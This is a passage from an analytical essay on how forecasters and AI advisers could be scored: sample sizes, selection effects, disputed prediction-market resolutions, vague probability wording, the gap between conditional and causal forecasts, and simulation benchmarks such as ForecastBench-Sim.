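Outcomes often share causes, although this section has so far treated each one as separate evidence. When outcomes share causes, a hundred of them may provide only as much evidence as ten or twenty independent ones. Statisticians call the smaller number the effective sample size.

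Five-day weather forecasts issued today and tomorrow have four days in common, so one unexpected storm can spoil both. Economists commonly compare forecasters with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average gap in scores by a measure of its spread. Lerch and colleagues describe a version that includes the correlations between nearby forecasts in that measure. Suppose score gaps one, two, three and four days apart have correlations of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The variance of the average is then 1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 5 times what it would be for independent forecasts, so Anna would need 3,920 daily forecasts instead of 784. Results from the hundred rain gauges are also correlated, since one weather system may wet dozens of them for days. A weather service might therefore need months instead of four days, which is still manageable.

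The loss is more serious for strategic questions. Suppose the analyst's twenty questions a year fall into five groups of four, each about a single conflict, and the score gaps within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of questions is then 20/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8 a year, and the time needed rises from 39 years to 98.

Asking more questions helps less when the questions are correlated. If every pair of questions in a year has a correlation of only 0.05, perhaps because one invasion or financial crisis affects them all, the effective number of independent questions for that year cannot exceed 1/0.05 = 20, even if thousands are asked. This weakens the proposal to replace one vague question about a treaty with hundreds of small, clear ones, since questions about the same treaty would probably be correlated.

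### The best of many

If a thousand people answered twenty yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about 21 of them would get at least 15 right. Those 21 would average ten right on the next twenty questions, but anyone who had met only them would take them for the top 2% of forecasters.

The usual remedy is to choose people on one set of questions and judge them on another. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for the American intelligence tournament, picked its superforecasters by their accuracy in one year and could then check them in the next. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) analyses 44 superforecasters in the tournament's second year, when they forecast 123 events, 23 of which happened. Because they were chosen on their first-year results, luck in that year could not improve their second-year scores. This method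 requires a second set of outcomes, which strategic forecasters may wait years for, though weather forecasters get them quickly.

Without fresh questions, evaluators can instead demand stronger evidence from every forecaster. In *The Copier Line* (2026), Dominus examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, a running public test of AI and human forecasters. For questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters see the market's price, which serves as a probability. Of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were shown. Two came close to showing that they could beat it, but nobody did so after a correction for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 527 tests, Anna would need about 2,250 outcomes instead of 784 to show that she was better than Ben.

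The leader in a large field also tends to fall back as more questions resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters' median on a preliminary ForecastBench table in March 2026, but only one was still above it in April, after more questions had resolved. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in calling the March result noise. It is probably right that the sample was too small, but that also makes the sample weak evidence that the superforecasters were better.

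A company selling an AI adviser could test hundreds of versions on past crises and show a ministry only the one that scored best. The ministry would need to know how many versions the company had tested to judge that score.

### Judging only the disasters

People often judge forecasters by whether they foresaw a single disaster, and governments rarely wait for hundreds of outcomes before doing so. Lerch and colleagues recall that after the financial crisis of 2007–08, the public attributed superior foresight to economists who had predicted it. In October 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each in a case about the failure to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

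If people check forecasts only after disasters, forecasters can get the best score by always predicting disaster. A forecaster who gave probability q to a disaster that then happened gets a Brier score of (1 − q)². Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 100% scores best. False alarms don't affect the score because nobody checks them. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, since an honest forecaster has to choose between giving good forecasts and looking good.

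They demonstrate this with a simulation. The quantity to predict follows a bell curve centred on zero. One forecaster makes the best possible use of a partial clue to each value, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over 10,000 cases, the good forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist does better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with the good forecaster's 1.35.

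Checking forecasts only after unusual outcomes can mislead even when everyone is honest. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) uses the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the manager reviews only days like this, the forecasts will look too low even if the forecasting software is perfectly calibrated, because demand on those days was unusually high.

The problem is worst where events are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues gave the good forecaster a much stronger clue, she came out ahead even on the extreme cases. A hurricane forecaster a day before landfall has stronger clues than anyone forecasting wars, so an inquiry held after a war is more likely to reward the wrong person than one held after a hurricane.

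The remedy is to sort cases by forecast instead of by outcome. An inquiry could collect every case in which an agency gave a 20% chance of invasion and count how many invasions followed. For this, the agency has to keep its warnings about wars that never happened. Statisticians have also designed scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration. In the simulation, these scores ranked the good forecaster first again. But Lerch and colleagues found that tests based on them were generally no better at detecting a difference in skill than tests based on ordinary scores, so giving disasters extra weight does not make up for having few of them.

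### Getting by with fewer outcomes

The figure of 784 depends heavily on Ben's being nearly as good as Anna. The number of outcomes falls with the square of the gap between them, as the same formula shows for other cases:

| True chance | Rival says | Independent outcomes needed | Years at twenty a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 784 | 39 |
| 20% | 30% | 502 | 25 |
| 50% | 80% | 87 | 4 |
| 90% | 50% | 18 | 1 |
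| 1% | 2% | 3,105 | 155 |

The bell-curve approximation is rough for the smallest sample, but the pattern is reliable. A forecaster who can tell that events are 90% likely when everyone else thinks they are toss-ups can demonstrate that skill within a year.

A former Good Judgment Project participant writes in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it takes on the order of 100 questions to separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. By the formula, 100 independent questions are enough to detect an error of about 28 percentage points when the true chance is 50%, or 22 points when it is 20%. Tournaments with about 100 questions can find forecasters who are much better than average,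 but they cannot reliably rank the best ones.

This matters for premise 2 of the argument, that a track record needs many outcomes. An AI system far better than any human adviser might need only a few dozen, provided that the events are predictable enough for its superiority to show. If the best possible forecast of a coup is 50%, even a perfect forecaster will look no better than someone who says 50% out of ignorance. Past outcomes can discredit very high estimates of the risk of nuclear war, since eighty years without one favour a constant risk of 1% a year over one of 10% by about 2,000 to 1. But choosing between 1% and 2% is as hard as before, and a gap that small can still matter a great deal.

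Pooling similar events can also shorten the wait, as it does for the Hurricane Center with rapid intensification. If a type of political upheaval has a 1% chance per country per year, the world's roughly 195 countries supply 3,100 country-years in about 16 years, though the wait would be longer if upheavals spread from one country to the next. Nuclear war is much harder to pool. Nine nuclear-armed states make 36 pairs, but we learn nothing from another peaceful year between Britain and France. An analyst could add conventional wars and border crises to the pool, but would then have to argue that forecasting them takes the same skill as forecasting nuclear war.

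Evaluators can also learn more from each outcome by replacing yes-or-no questions with questions about quantities. For example, they can ask for the probability of every possible death toll in a border clash, instead of asking whether it will kill more than 1,000 people. Lerch and colleagues describe a score for such forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. The gain is largest for rare events. For a quantity that follows a bell curve, learning only whether it passed its midpoint gives about 64% as much information about its average as learning the number itself. Learning only whether it passed a level that it exceeds one time in a hundred gives about 7%, so one exact figure is worth around 14 yes-or-no answers. Deaths in war do not follow a bell curve. A few wars account for most of them, and someone who forecasts skirmishes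 well may be unable to predict which one will become a great war.

Several researchers have tried to identify good forecasters sooner. Tetlock's *Vita* lists a 2025 *Management Science* article with Pavel Atanasov and Ezra Karger titled *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*. Another approach is to score people before any question resolves. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* gives the example of an intelligence agency that is hiring forecasters and cannot wait for enough events to happen. The agency can measure how close each candidate's forecasts come to a proxy for the truth, such as the average forecast of a large crowd.

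Scoring forecasters against a crowd's forecast can measure their skill better than scoring them against the outcome, because the outcome is always 0 or 1 even when the true chance was 50%. If the crowd's forecast is 50%, Anna beats Ben by 0.01 on every question, without the swings that made her wait for 784 outcomes. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that scoring against the crowd measured skill more efficiently than scoring against outcomes, in simulations and in a study with 894 participants. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, small groups and even single forecasters chosen for their closeness to the crowd were later roughly as accurate as much larger crowds.

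The method works only if the crowd is right. If the crowd says 56% when the true chance is 50%, Ben's 60% is closer to the crowd's forecast than Anna's 50%, so he beats her however many questions there are. An agency can use a crowd to find forecasters who are as good as the crowd, but not better ones. An AI system that was more accurate than every human forecaster would lose points on the questions where it was right and they were wrong, until the outcomes showed who had been right.

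## What if people cannot agree on what happened?

People can tell which forecaster was right only if they agree on what happened. Meteorologists and bakers seldom have to argue about that, but forecasts about politics and society sometimes cannot be checked, for four reasons. The wording may be too vague. Something may happen that the question's author never considered, such as a president fleeing abroad without resigning. The evidence may be secret, or nobody may have collected it. And some outcomes, such as whether a policy worked, are matters of judgment, so people with the same evidence can still disagree.

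In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate past forecasts looking ten or more years ahead had been. His employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how far to rely on such forecasts when making grants. He found it hard to learn much from them, and many were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, someone predicted that a "central data storage facility" with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The network that became the internet grew throughout those years, so when the prediction came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions. Another 1964 prediction was that weather forecasts would be "reliable" by 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be.

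Other forecasts were precise, but the data to check them were missing. One from 1967 predicted that the American population aged 14 and over would be about 232 million in 2000. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. The researchers also had to guess whether 400 cities had passed a million inhabitants by 2000, because their sources gave figures for other years. Nobody was trying to hide these numbers, but people often do try to hide numbers in strategic matters, as with Russia's warheads under New START.

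Careful wording can remove vagueness, and naming a data source in advance makes missing evidence less likely. But these steps do little to settle a question like "Did the policy work?", because the answer depends on which aims people care about and on what would have happened without the policy.

### "A serious possibility"

A forecast can be impossible to score even when everyone agrees on what happened. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies jointly concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had approved the estimate. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean something much less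 likely. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. One had been thinking of 20%, another of 80%, and the rest were in between.

No attack came in 1951. The board members had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" but meant different probabilities by it. The estimate's Brier score is 0.04 if the phrase meant 20%, 0.42 if it meant Kent's 65%, and 0.64 if it meant 80%.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned probabilities to phrases. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10. They reserved "possible" for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and forbade modifiers such as "serious". Some colleagues pasted the table on their office walls, and others laughed at it. Kent's more thoughtful opponents, whom he called "poets", argued that he was giving language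 a bogus precision, and that many readers would take in only the general drift of an estimate however carefully it was worded. Kent gave up the idea of printing the table in the back of every estimate.

The poets were right that a number can make weak evidence look strong. But Kent's 65% was based on the same evidence as "serious possibility", and the official could have challenged it before acting on it. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey in which intelligence readers and writers largely agreed on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but disagreed a good deal about other expressions.

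### Turning a claim into questions

Stating a probability as a number makes it precise, but the event must be defined just as carefully. The clairvoyance test, which Tetlock and colleagues used for their questions about nuclear powers, can check that definition. If someone who could see the future would still have to ask what the question meant, people will probably argue about the answer later.

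Suppose a minister wants to know whether NATO will weaken by the end of 2031. A clairvoyant could describe every summit, budget and military exercise until then and still not know what to say. An analyst might replace the claim with questions like these:

| Question | What a clear answer would leave open |
|---|---|
| Will any member give formal notice of withdrawal by 31 December 2031? | Whether the members that stay would fight for one another |
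| Will at least 20 members spend 3% of national income or more on defence in 2031, by NATO's published figures? | Whether they are spending more out of commitment or because they no longer trust their allies |
| Will the United States report fewer than 50,000 troops in Europe on that date? | Whether it would send more in a crisis |
| If a member invokes the mutual-defence clause by then, will at least ten others send forces within 60 days? | Everything, unless a member invokes it |

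Forecasters can put a probability on each of these questions, and two advisers who disagree about NATO can find out which future events they disagree about. However, the minister wanted to know whether the allies would come if someone attacked. Only the last question is close to that, and it will probably never resolve. The others will resolve whatever happens, but someone has to interpret the answers. A rise in defence spending could mean the alliance is stronger or weaker.

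The analyst could combine the answers into an index of alliance strength, but would have to decide how much weight to give each one. People who would have argued in 2031 about whether NATO had weakened will instead argue in 2026 about the weights. That is still an improvement, because nobody yet knows for certain which weights will favour their side.

Writing precise questions also takes time and skill. Muehlhauser suggests getting help from specialists in question-writing, or accepting that a forecast is imprecise and may never be scored, but at least records what someone expected. A foreign ministry might reasonably do both, though it could build a track record only from the precise forecasts.

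### The "invasion" of Venezuela

Prediction markets, where people bet on events by buying shares that pay out if they are right, have a strong incentive to word questions well, but disputes over wording still arise. On 3 January 2026, American special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, in a raid that killed 75 people, according to Quartz. Boing Boing's *Polymarket refuses to pay $10.5 million in Venezuela “invasion” bets*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that users of the betting site Polymarket had about $10.5 million at stake at the time on whether the United States would "invade" Venezuela.

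Polymarket had defined an invasion as a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". It ruled that neither a "snatch-and-extract" mission nor President Trump's statement that the United States would "run" the country was enough to qualify. The market's odds of an invasion by 31 January fell below 5%, according to Newser's *Betting Market*. Some traders who had staked tens of thousands of dollars accused the company of changing its criteria, and one called the ruling "plainly absurd".

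Polymarket's definition was more careful than the bare word "invasion", but it depended on what the attackers intended. Even someone who had watched the whole raid would still have had to decide whether removing a president and promising to run his country amounts to seeking control of territory. Polymarket could have asked whether American troops would hold a Venezuelan town for 72 hours, which would have been much easier to settle. But a neighbouring government that relied on the answer would have had no warning of the raid, which was the event that mattered.

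### Judges with a stake

Polymarket does not rule on most disputed outcomes itself. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750. The answer stands if nobody challenges it. If someone does, the question can go to a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, who may also have bet on the outcome.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why this is dangerous in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*. Once it is clear that an event has not happened, shares in "yes" cost almost nothing. Suppose a trader buys a million of them at two cents each, for $20,000, and then swings the vote to "yes". Each share pays a dollar, so the trader makes a profit of $980,000. Something similar seems to have happened in March 2025, in a market with about $7 million of trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. There was no qualifying agreement,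 as anyone could check. Someone still proposed "yes", and the final ruling was "yes" even after a challenge. Polymarket blamed a large holder of UMA tokens.

A few accounts held enough voting power to pass a ruling. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how prediction markets work, found that the five largest UMA accounts held 45.6% of the votes, and that the largest 13 held more than the 65% needed. Liu and colleagues examined 3,029 past markets with challenged outcomes and found that in 24 of them, the possible gain from a false ruling was larger than the stake needed to control the vote.

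Honest rulings are also harder to accept when the judges have a stake in the outcome. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with more than $200 million of trading on whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and people disagreed about whether that was a suit. The first answer was "yes", and after a dispute it became "no". Both answers drew accusations of manipulation, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. UMA's co-founder rejected the accusations, but traders who had lost money could point to the voters' own bets, whether or not those bets had affected anyone's vote.

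A government that grades its own policy has the same conflict of interest and more power over the result. Ministers gain from a verdict that the policy worked. They can also choose what counts as success, keep the evidence secret and decide who does the grading. The opposition has the opposite interest and will reject a favourable verdict.

Such grading also distorts advisers' track records. If officials call every policy a success, an adviser who always gives success a 100% chance gets a perfect Brier score. A ministry that chose an AI system by its track record could end up with the one that best predicted how ministers would judge their own policies.

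### Settling on an answer

Most questions that are carefully written resolve without trouble. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed events among 140,582 on Polymarket up to October 2025, or about 0.4%, though these had attracted $972 million of trading. Many disputes are mundane. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 votes by UMA holders and found that in 54% the ruling was only that someone had proposed an answer too early.

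AI systems can now write clear questions in bulk. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language models produce 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. An experienced forecaster checked 100 of them and found three that could not be resolved, one because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. From this they estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound. Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions, has had to cancel about 8% of its questions.

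These figures are weaker evidence about strategic questions than they seem to be. Bosse and colleagues' system started with 14,073 questions and kept roughly one in nine, after discarding duplicates and any question that its checks did not rate as very certain to be resolvable. All the remaining questions were due within three months. This first round would probably have removed a minister's question about NATO. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, later dropped another 82 questions for mismatched dates, ambiguous criteria or doubtful answers.

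Fixing the criteria in advance helps most when the rivals do it together. Tetlock and colleagues propose that opposing schools of thought negotiate bets on the issues they disagree on, so that neither can change the test after losing. But nobody can foresee every case. Wen and colleagues asked language models to predict from the rules alone which Polymarket questions would be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that disputes come mainly from the way events unfold. Stronger models might do better, so this is weak evidence that the wording holds no clues.

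When the criteria don't settle what happened, someone has to decide. A ministry could name an independent panel now and ask its own advisers for the probability that the panel will say in 2031 that NATO has weakened. The forecast is then precise even if nobody has defined exactly what counts as weakening. Muehlhauser calls this the "human judge" approach and thinks it could make almost any forecast checkable, though often at a prohibitive cost.

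The panel need not be infallible, but its mistakes make a track record slower to build. Take a forecaster who can tell that events are 90% likely when everyone else says 50%. With perfect judging, she needs about 18 independent outcomes to prove her skill. Now suppose that the panel gets one answer in ten wrong, at random. It will say "yes" in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, so 82% becomes her best forecast, and the number of outcomes she needs rises to

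31.4 × 0.82 × 0.18/0.32² ≈ 45.

If the panel is wrong one time in four, she needs about 165 outcomes. These figures assume the mistakes are random. If the panel leans towards the government, more outcomes won't remove the bias from the record.

Liu and colleagues suggest a way to discipline biased judges. Anyone who thinks a vote was wrong could appeal to an independent reviewer, and people who had voted for a false answer would lose the money they had put up. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not work for ambiguous questions, because they have no correct answer to check the votes against.

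Another option is to leave the dispute open and score the forecasts under each reading. Someone who gave a 70% chance of an American invasion of Venezuela would score 0.09 if the raid counts and 0.49 if it does not. That difference changes the average by 0.004 over 100 questions but by 0.08 over five, which could easily reverse a ranking. Tetlock and colleagues recoded several contested cases in their 25-year study, and their comparison of experts with non-experts hardly changed. Strategic advisers have few outcomes to be scored on, so their standing would more often depend on a dispute over one word.

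AI judges would be cheaper than panels, and they would not need to hold bets. Wen and colleagues gave five language models 259 disputed Polymarket questions and let them search for information from before the final ruling. The best model agreed with the ruling in 90% of cases and the worst in 71%. These figures measure agreement with the token holders, not accuracy, so a model that correctly answered "no" on the minerals deal would have counted as wrong. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) recommends using language models for questions that automatic data feeds cannot handle, and keeping people for the truly ambiguous ones.

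Bosse and colleagues compared their AI judges with a careful human and found four errors in 100 questions. The models had most trouble with databases they could not search properly and with obscure events that did not happen. In one case, several copies of a model were asked whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. They found no news of it and wrongly took that as proof that it had not. Classified evidence would be even harder to reach. Using several copies of a model gives only limited protection, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A model that judges its own forecasts may also misread a question the same way twice and mark its own error as correct.

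## Can advice be scored in the way predictions are?

A good panel could decide whether one country attacked another, but it could not observe whether the attack would still have happened if a third country had acted differently. Advice depends on claims about what would happen under different choices. Suppose a minister must decide whether to send troops to the border of an ally whose neighbour may attack within the year. An adviser who recommends sending them believes that an attack is less likely with the troops there than without them. Once the troops are sent, nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so that half of the adviser's claim can never be checked, however long people wait and however carefully she worded it.

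Advice about the weather can mostly be scored, because taking an umbrella does not alter the rain. Once it has rained, we know that someone without an umbrella would have got wet, so one outcome is enough to score both options. Advice to send troops to a border is harder to score. A minister sends them in the hope of changing what the neighbour does, so we cannot tell from the neighbour's response what it would have done if the troops had stayed home.

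People tend to fill in unobserved outcomes according to their politics. In the early 1990s Philip Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives thought it probably would, and liberals thought it probably would not. Tetlock (2015) recalls in *Edge Master Class 2015* that the answers followed ideology so closely that the question could have been used to test for it. Both sides could easily imagine a world without Reagan, since they accepted that he had nearly been assassinated in 1981, but they disagreed about what would have happened in it.

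### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

The minister could ask for three kinds of forecast. A plain forecast gives the chance that the neighbour attacks within a year. A conditional forecast gives the chance that it attacks if she sends troops. A causal forecast gives the difference that sending troops would make to the chance of an attack. She needs the causal forecast, but it is easy to mistake a pair of conditional forecasts for one.

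The table shows 1,000 invented border disputes. Governments usually send troops when a border is tense and seldom when it is quiet.

| Border | Troops sent? | Disputes | Attacks | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Yes | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| Tense | No | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Quiet | Yes | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Quiet | No | 750 | 30 | 4% |
| All | Yes | 200 | 46 | 23% |
| All | No | 800 | 55 | 7% |

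An adviser who knew only the totals would give a plain forecast of 10%, and conditional forecasts of 23% with troops and 7% without. These numbers are perfectly calibrated. But a minister who took the gap between 23% and 7% for the effect of the troops would think that troops triple the danger, when they reduce it on both kinds of border. Attacks are more common where there are troops because governments send troops to dangerous places. If governments respond only to tension, sending troops to all 1,000 borders would lead to 76 attacks and sending them to none would lead to 132, so the correct causal forecast is that troops lower the chance of an attack by 5.6 percentage points.

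Such an adviser could have an excellent track record until someone acted on her forecasts. If ministers took the 23% figure as a warning against sending troops and stopped sending them, attacks would rise from 101 to 132. The 7% forecast for borders without troops would also become inaccurate, because 13% of those borders would now be attacked. Her record comes from a period when governments sent troops to tense borders, so it is a poor guide to what happens when they stop.

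In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes asking the language model Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damages. The model's answer was 62% if the United States legislated a pause in training the most advanced AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. The model gave the pause a 1.5% chance, reasoning that Congress would pass such a law only after some great shock. It did not expect the pause itself to cause disasters. FutureSearch considers this a well-reasoned conditional forecast that would badly mislead a policymaker who wanted to know what a pause would do.

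Conditional forecasts are also slow to check, because they can be scored only if the condition comes true. Anna, the invented forecaster who needed 784 outcomes to show she was better than Ben, would need about 52,000 questions if each condition had a 1.5% chance of coming true. A forecast whose condition never comes true can be checked only against the adviser's other numbers. For example, the unconditional forecast should equal the average of the forecasts with and without the condition, weighted by the chance of each case.

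AI forecasters often fail simpler checks than this. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found that a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 gave related events probabilities that could not all be right. The researchers trained a second model to read the forecaster's reasoning and reconcile the probabilities, which reduced the inconsistencies by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Their checks covered opposites, complete lists of outcomes and nested thresholds, but not conditional forecasts. An adviser could pass every such check and still be wrong about the effect of the troops.

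### Asking for the effect directly

A minister could tell an AI adviser to forecast only the effects of her decision and ignore what the decision reveals about the world. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* recommends this, but concedes that there is no guarantee anyone could grade the answer afterwards.

The blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes another approach, which came up in conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind ForecastBench. For example, to estimate whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy, a forecaster should compare worlds that start with the same economy and differ only in who wins, because a bad economy might cause the victory and then persist. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to work through, but a machine could do it. At least one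 company already tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

In the border example, an adviser can estimate the effect of sending troops correctly by adding one variable, tension, and comparing borders that were equally tense. But she has to know that tension matters and be able to measure it, and some of earlier governments' reasons for sending troops may still be secret. Adding variables can also make the estimate worse. If she compared only borders where the neighbour later withdrew its own forces, she might miss the effect of the troops altogether, because they may have prevented an attack by causing that withdrawal.

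FutureSearch makes causal forecasts only for decisions that meet four conditions: one specific person is deciding, she supplies the background, she will decide soon, and the decision is hard to reverse. The company tells its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with her and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical, including how other people would react. From reading the AI's reasoning, FutureSearch judges that this works as well as advice from a great human forecaster. The track record it offers customers is that of the underlying forecaster. A charity deciding on a grant usually meets the four conditions. A treaty may fail three of them, because it may need the approval of a cabinet and a parliament, take years to negotiate, and include a right of withdrawal.

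### Forecasts that change what they predict

Advice that someone follows can make the forecast behind it look wrong. Suppose the neighbour would attack 60% of the time if the adviser gave no warning. The minister sends more troops when the adviser announces a higher probability, and every ten points in the announced probability lowers the true chance of attack by five points. If the adviser announces 60%, attacks follow only 30% of the time, and after a few years she has a reputation for false alarms. To look well calibrated, she has to announce 40%, because attacks then come 40% of the time.

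Perdomo and colleagues (2020) use the term "performative prediction" for prediction that influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of their examples, a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it judges him risky, which makes him more likely to default. They call a forecast "performatively stable" if it is the best forecast for the world it brings about, as 40% is here. They distinguish this from the forecast that scores best once its own influence is taken into account, which in the border example is 42.5%, with an expected Brier score of 0.239 instead of 0.240 for 40%. The difference is tiny, but it means the Brier score no longer gives the adviser a reason to announce exactly what she believes will happen.

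The minister has no reason to want the best-scoring forecast, because announcing 60% leads to fewer attacks than announcing 40%, for as long as she keeps believing it. The adviser could avoid this conflict by saying "60% if you do nothing", but the minister would then act, and the forecast could not be scored because its condition would not be met.

A forecast can also bring about its own outcome. If the adviser says that a rival has a 5% chance of attacking, both armies might stay in their barracks and an attack might come 5% of the time. If she says 70%, the government might mobilise, the rival might take this for preparation to invade, and an attack might come 70% of the time. An adviser who always said 5% and one who always said 70% would both get perfect calibration scores, even though the second adviser's forecasts would be causing wars.

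Forecasters of epidemics face a similar difficulty, since rising case numbers prompt people to act. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models unlabelled numbers from the early, rising part of 50 simulated epidemics. A public-health measure later brought each epidemic under control. More capable models gave worse forecasts because they extrapolated the exponential growth. When growth was linear and ended in the same kind of drop, more capable models did better, as usual. On real COVID-19 data, the more capable models again did worse when given only numbers, but did better once the researchers named the country and the starting date. With that information, the models may have accounted for the public's response, or they may have reproduced the epidemic's course from memory. Naming the country did not help with hyperinflation, even though the models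 nearly always identified the crisis when asked.

### Replaying a game

In a simulation, researchers can observe what would have happened under an option that nobody took. IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, used this approach in a programme called FOCUS. Organisations draw most of their lessons from claims about what would have happened, but little research had measured the accuracy of such claims when the programme began, according to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*. IARPA had hundreds of people forecast outcomes in complex simulations, including a pandemic simulator and the computer game *Civilization V*, according to Quartz's *how individuals and companies can get better at making decisions*.

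One study from the programme offers very weak evidence on whether a record of plain forecasts can identify good advisers. In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) asked teams of three to work out how simulated games would have gone under different circumstances. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about what actually happened made the teams' answers very slightly worse. The effect was too small to prove much, but a ministry that picks its advisers by their plain forecasts assumes that favouring accurate forecasters improves the advice.

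For AI systems, nearly all the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Alexander reports that about a year earlier its researchers had tested AI models on conditional questions and found them significantly worse than on plain ones, as though the models did not fully grasp the idea. The researchers expected gradual improvement. They thought that current models were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and would not guess how they compared with an average smart person. ForecastBench cannot settle this, since its questions are plain ones with yes-or-no answers, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

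The institute now uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players build cities, develop technology and fight wars. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the method. Computer-controlled civilisations play 60 turns, then the forecaster reads a report on the state of the game and answers questions about later turns, up to turn 270. For a plain question, the researchers let the game continue. For a causal question, they copy the saved game, change one thing, run the copy and score the forecast against the result.

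In two pilot tests, Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and told nine language models about the change. On average, every model's revised forecasts were closer to the outcome in the altered game than its original forecasts were, but the gains in score were small, between 0.013 and 0.062. In a separate check, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing. With the switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The model therefore had trouble with the change of government, not with the conditional wording. Perhaps models adjust in the right direction and still forecast altered games badly. These models all date from 2025, and Lee and colleagues describe the pilots as demonstrations.

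The researchers also could not fully separate the effect of a change from luck in the pilots, because they compared each forecast with a single run of the altered game. They propose running the same game many times with different random numbers. By the standard used to compare Anna and Ben, showing that troops cut the risk of attack from 50% to 30% would take about 90 runs with troops and 90 without, which is easy to do in a game.

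There is some evidence on how far a good score in Freeciv would carry over to real decisions, but so far it covers only plain questions, not causal ones. The rankings of 30 models in the game and on ForecastBench's questions about real data had a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Alexander argues that even if the real world is harder to forecast than a game, the gap between a model's plain and causal forecasts may be similar in both.

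There are reasons to doubt this. Freeciv's rules state the effects of becoming a republic, and a language model may have read them. No such rules exist for alliances. Lee and colleagues point out that the computer-controlled players also follow fixed rules, so skill at forecasting them may not transfer to human-like opponents who adapt. These players don't hear the forecasts either, so a forecast can't lead them to prevent or bring about what it predicts.

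The altered games also cannot test whether a forecaster confuses evidence with cause, the mistake that the border table illustrates. When a researcher edits a saved game, the edit is not evidence of anything else about that game, so the forecaster cannot make this mistake. A better test would also ask about games in which a civilisation became a republic on its own, perhaps because it was already rich, and check whether the AI's answers differed between the two cases. Lee and colleagues have designed such questions but have not yet released them.

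### Trials, accidents and repeated decisions

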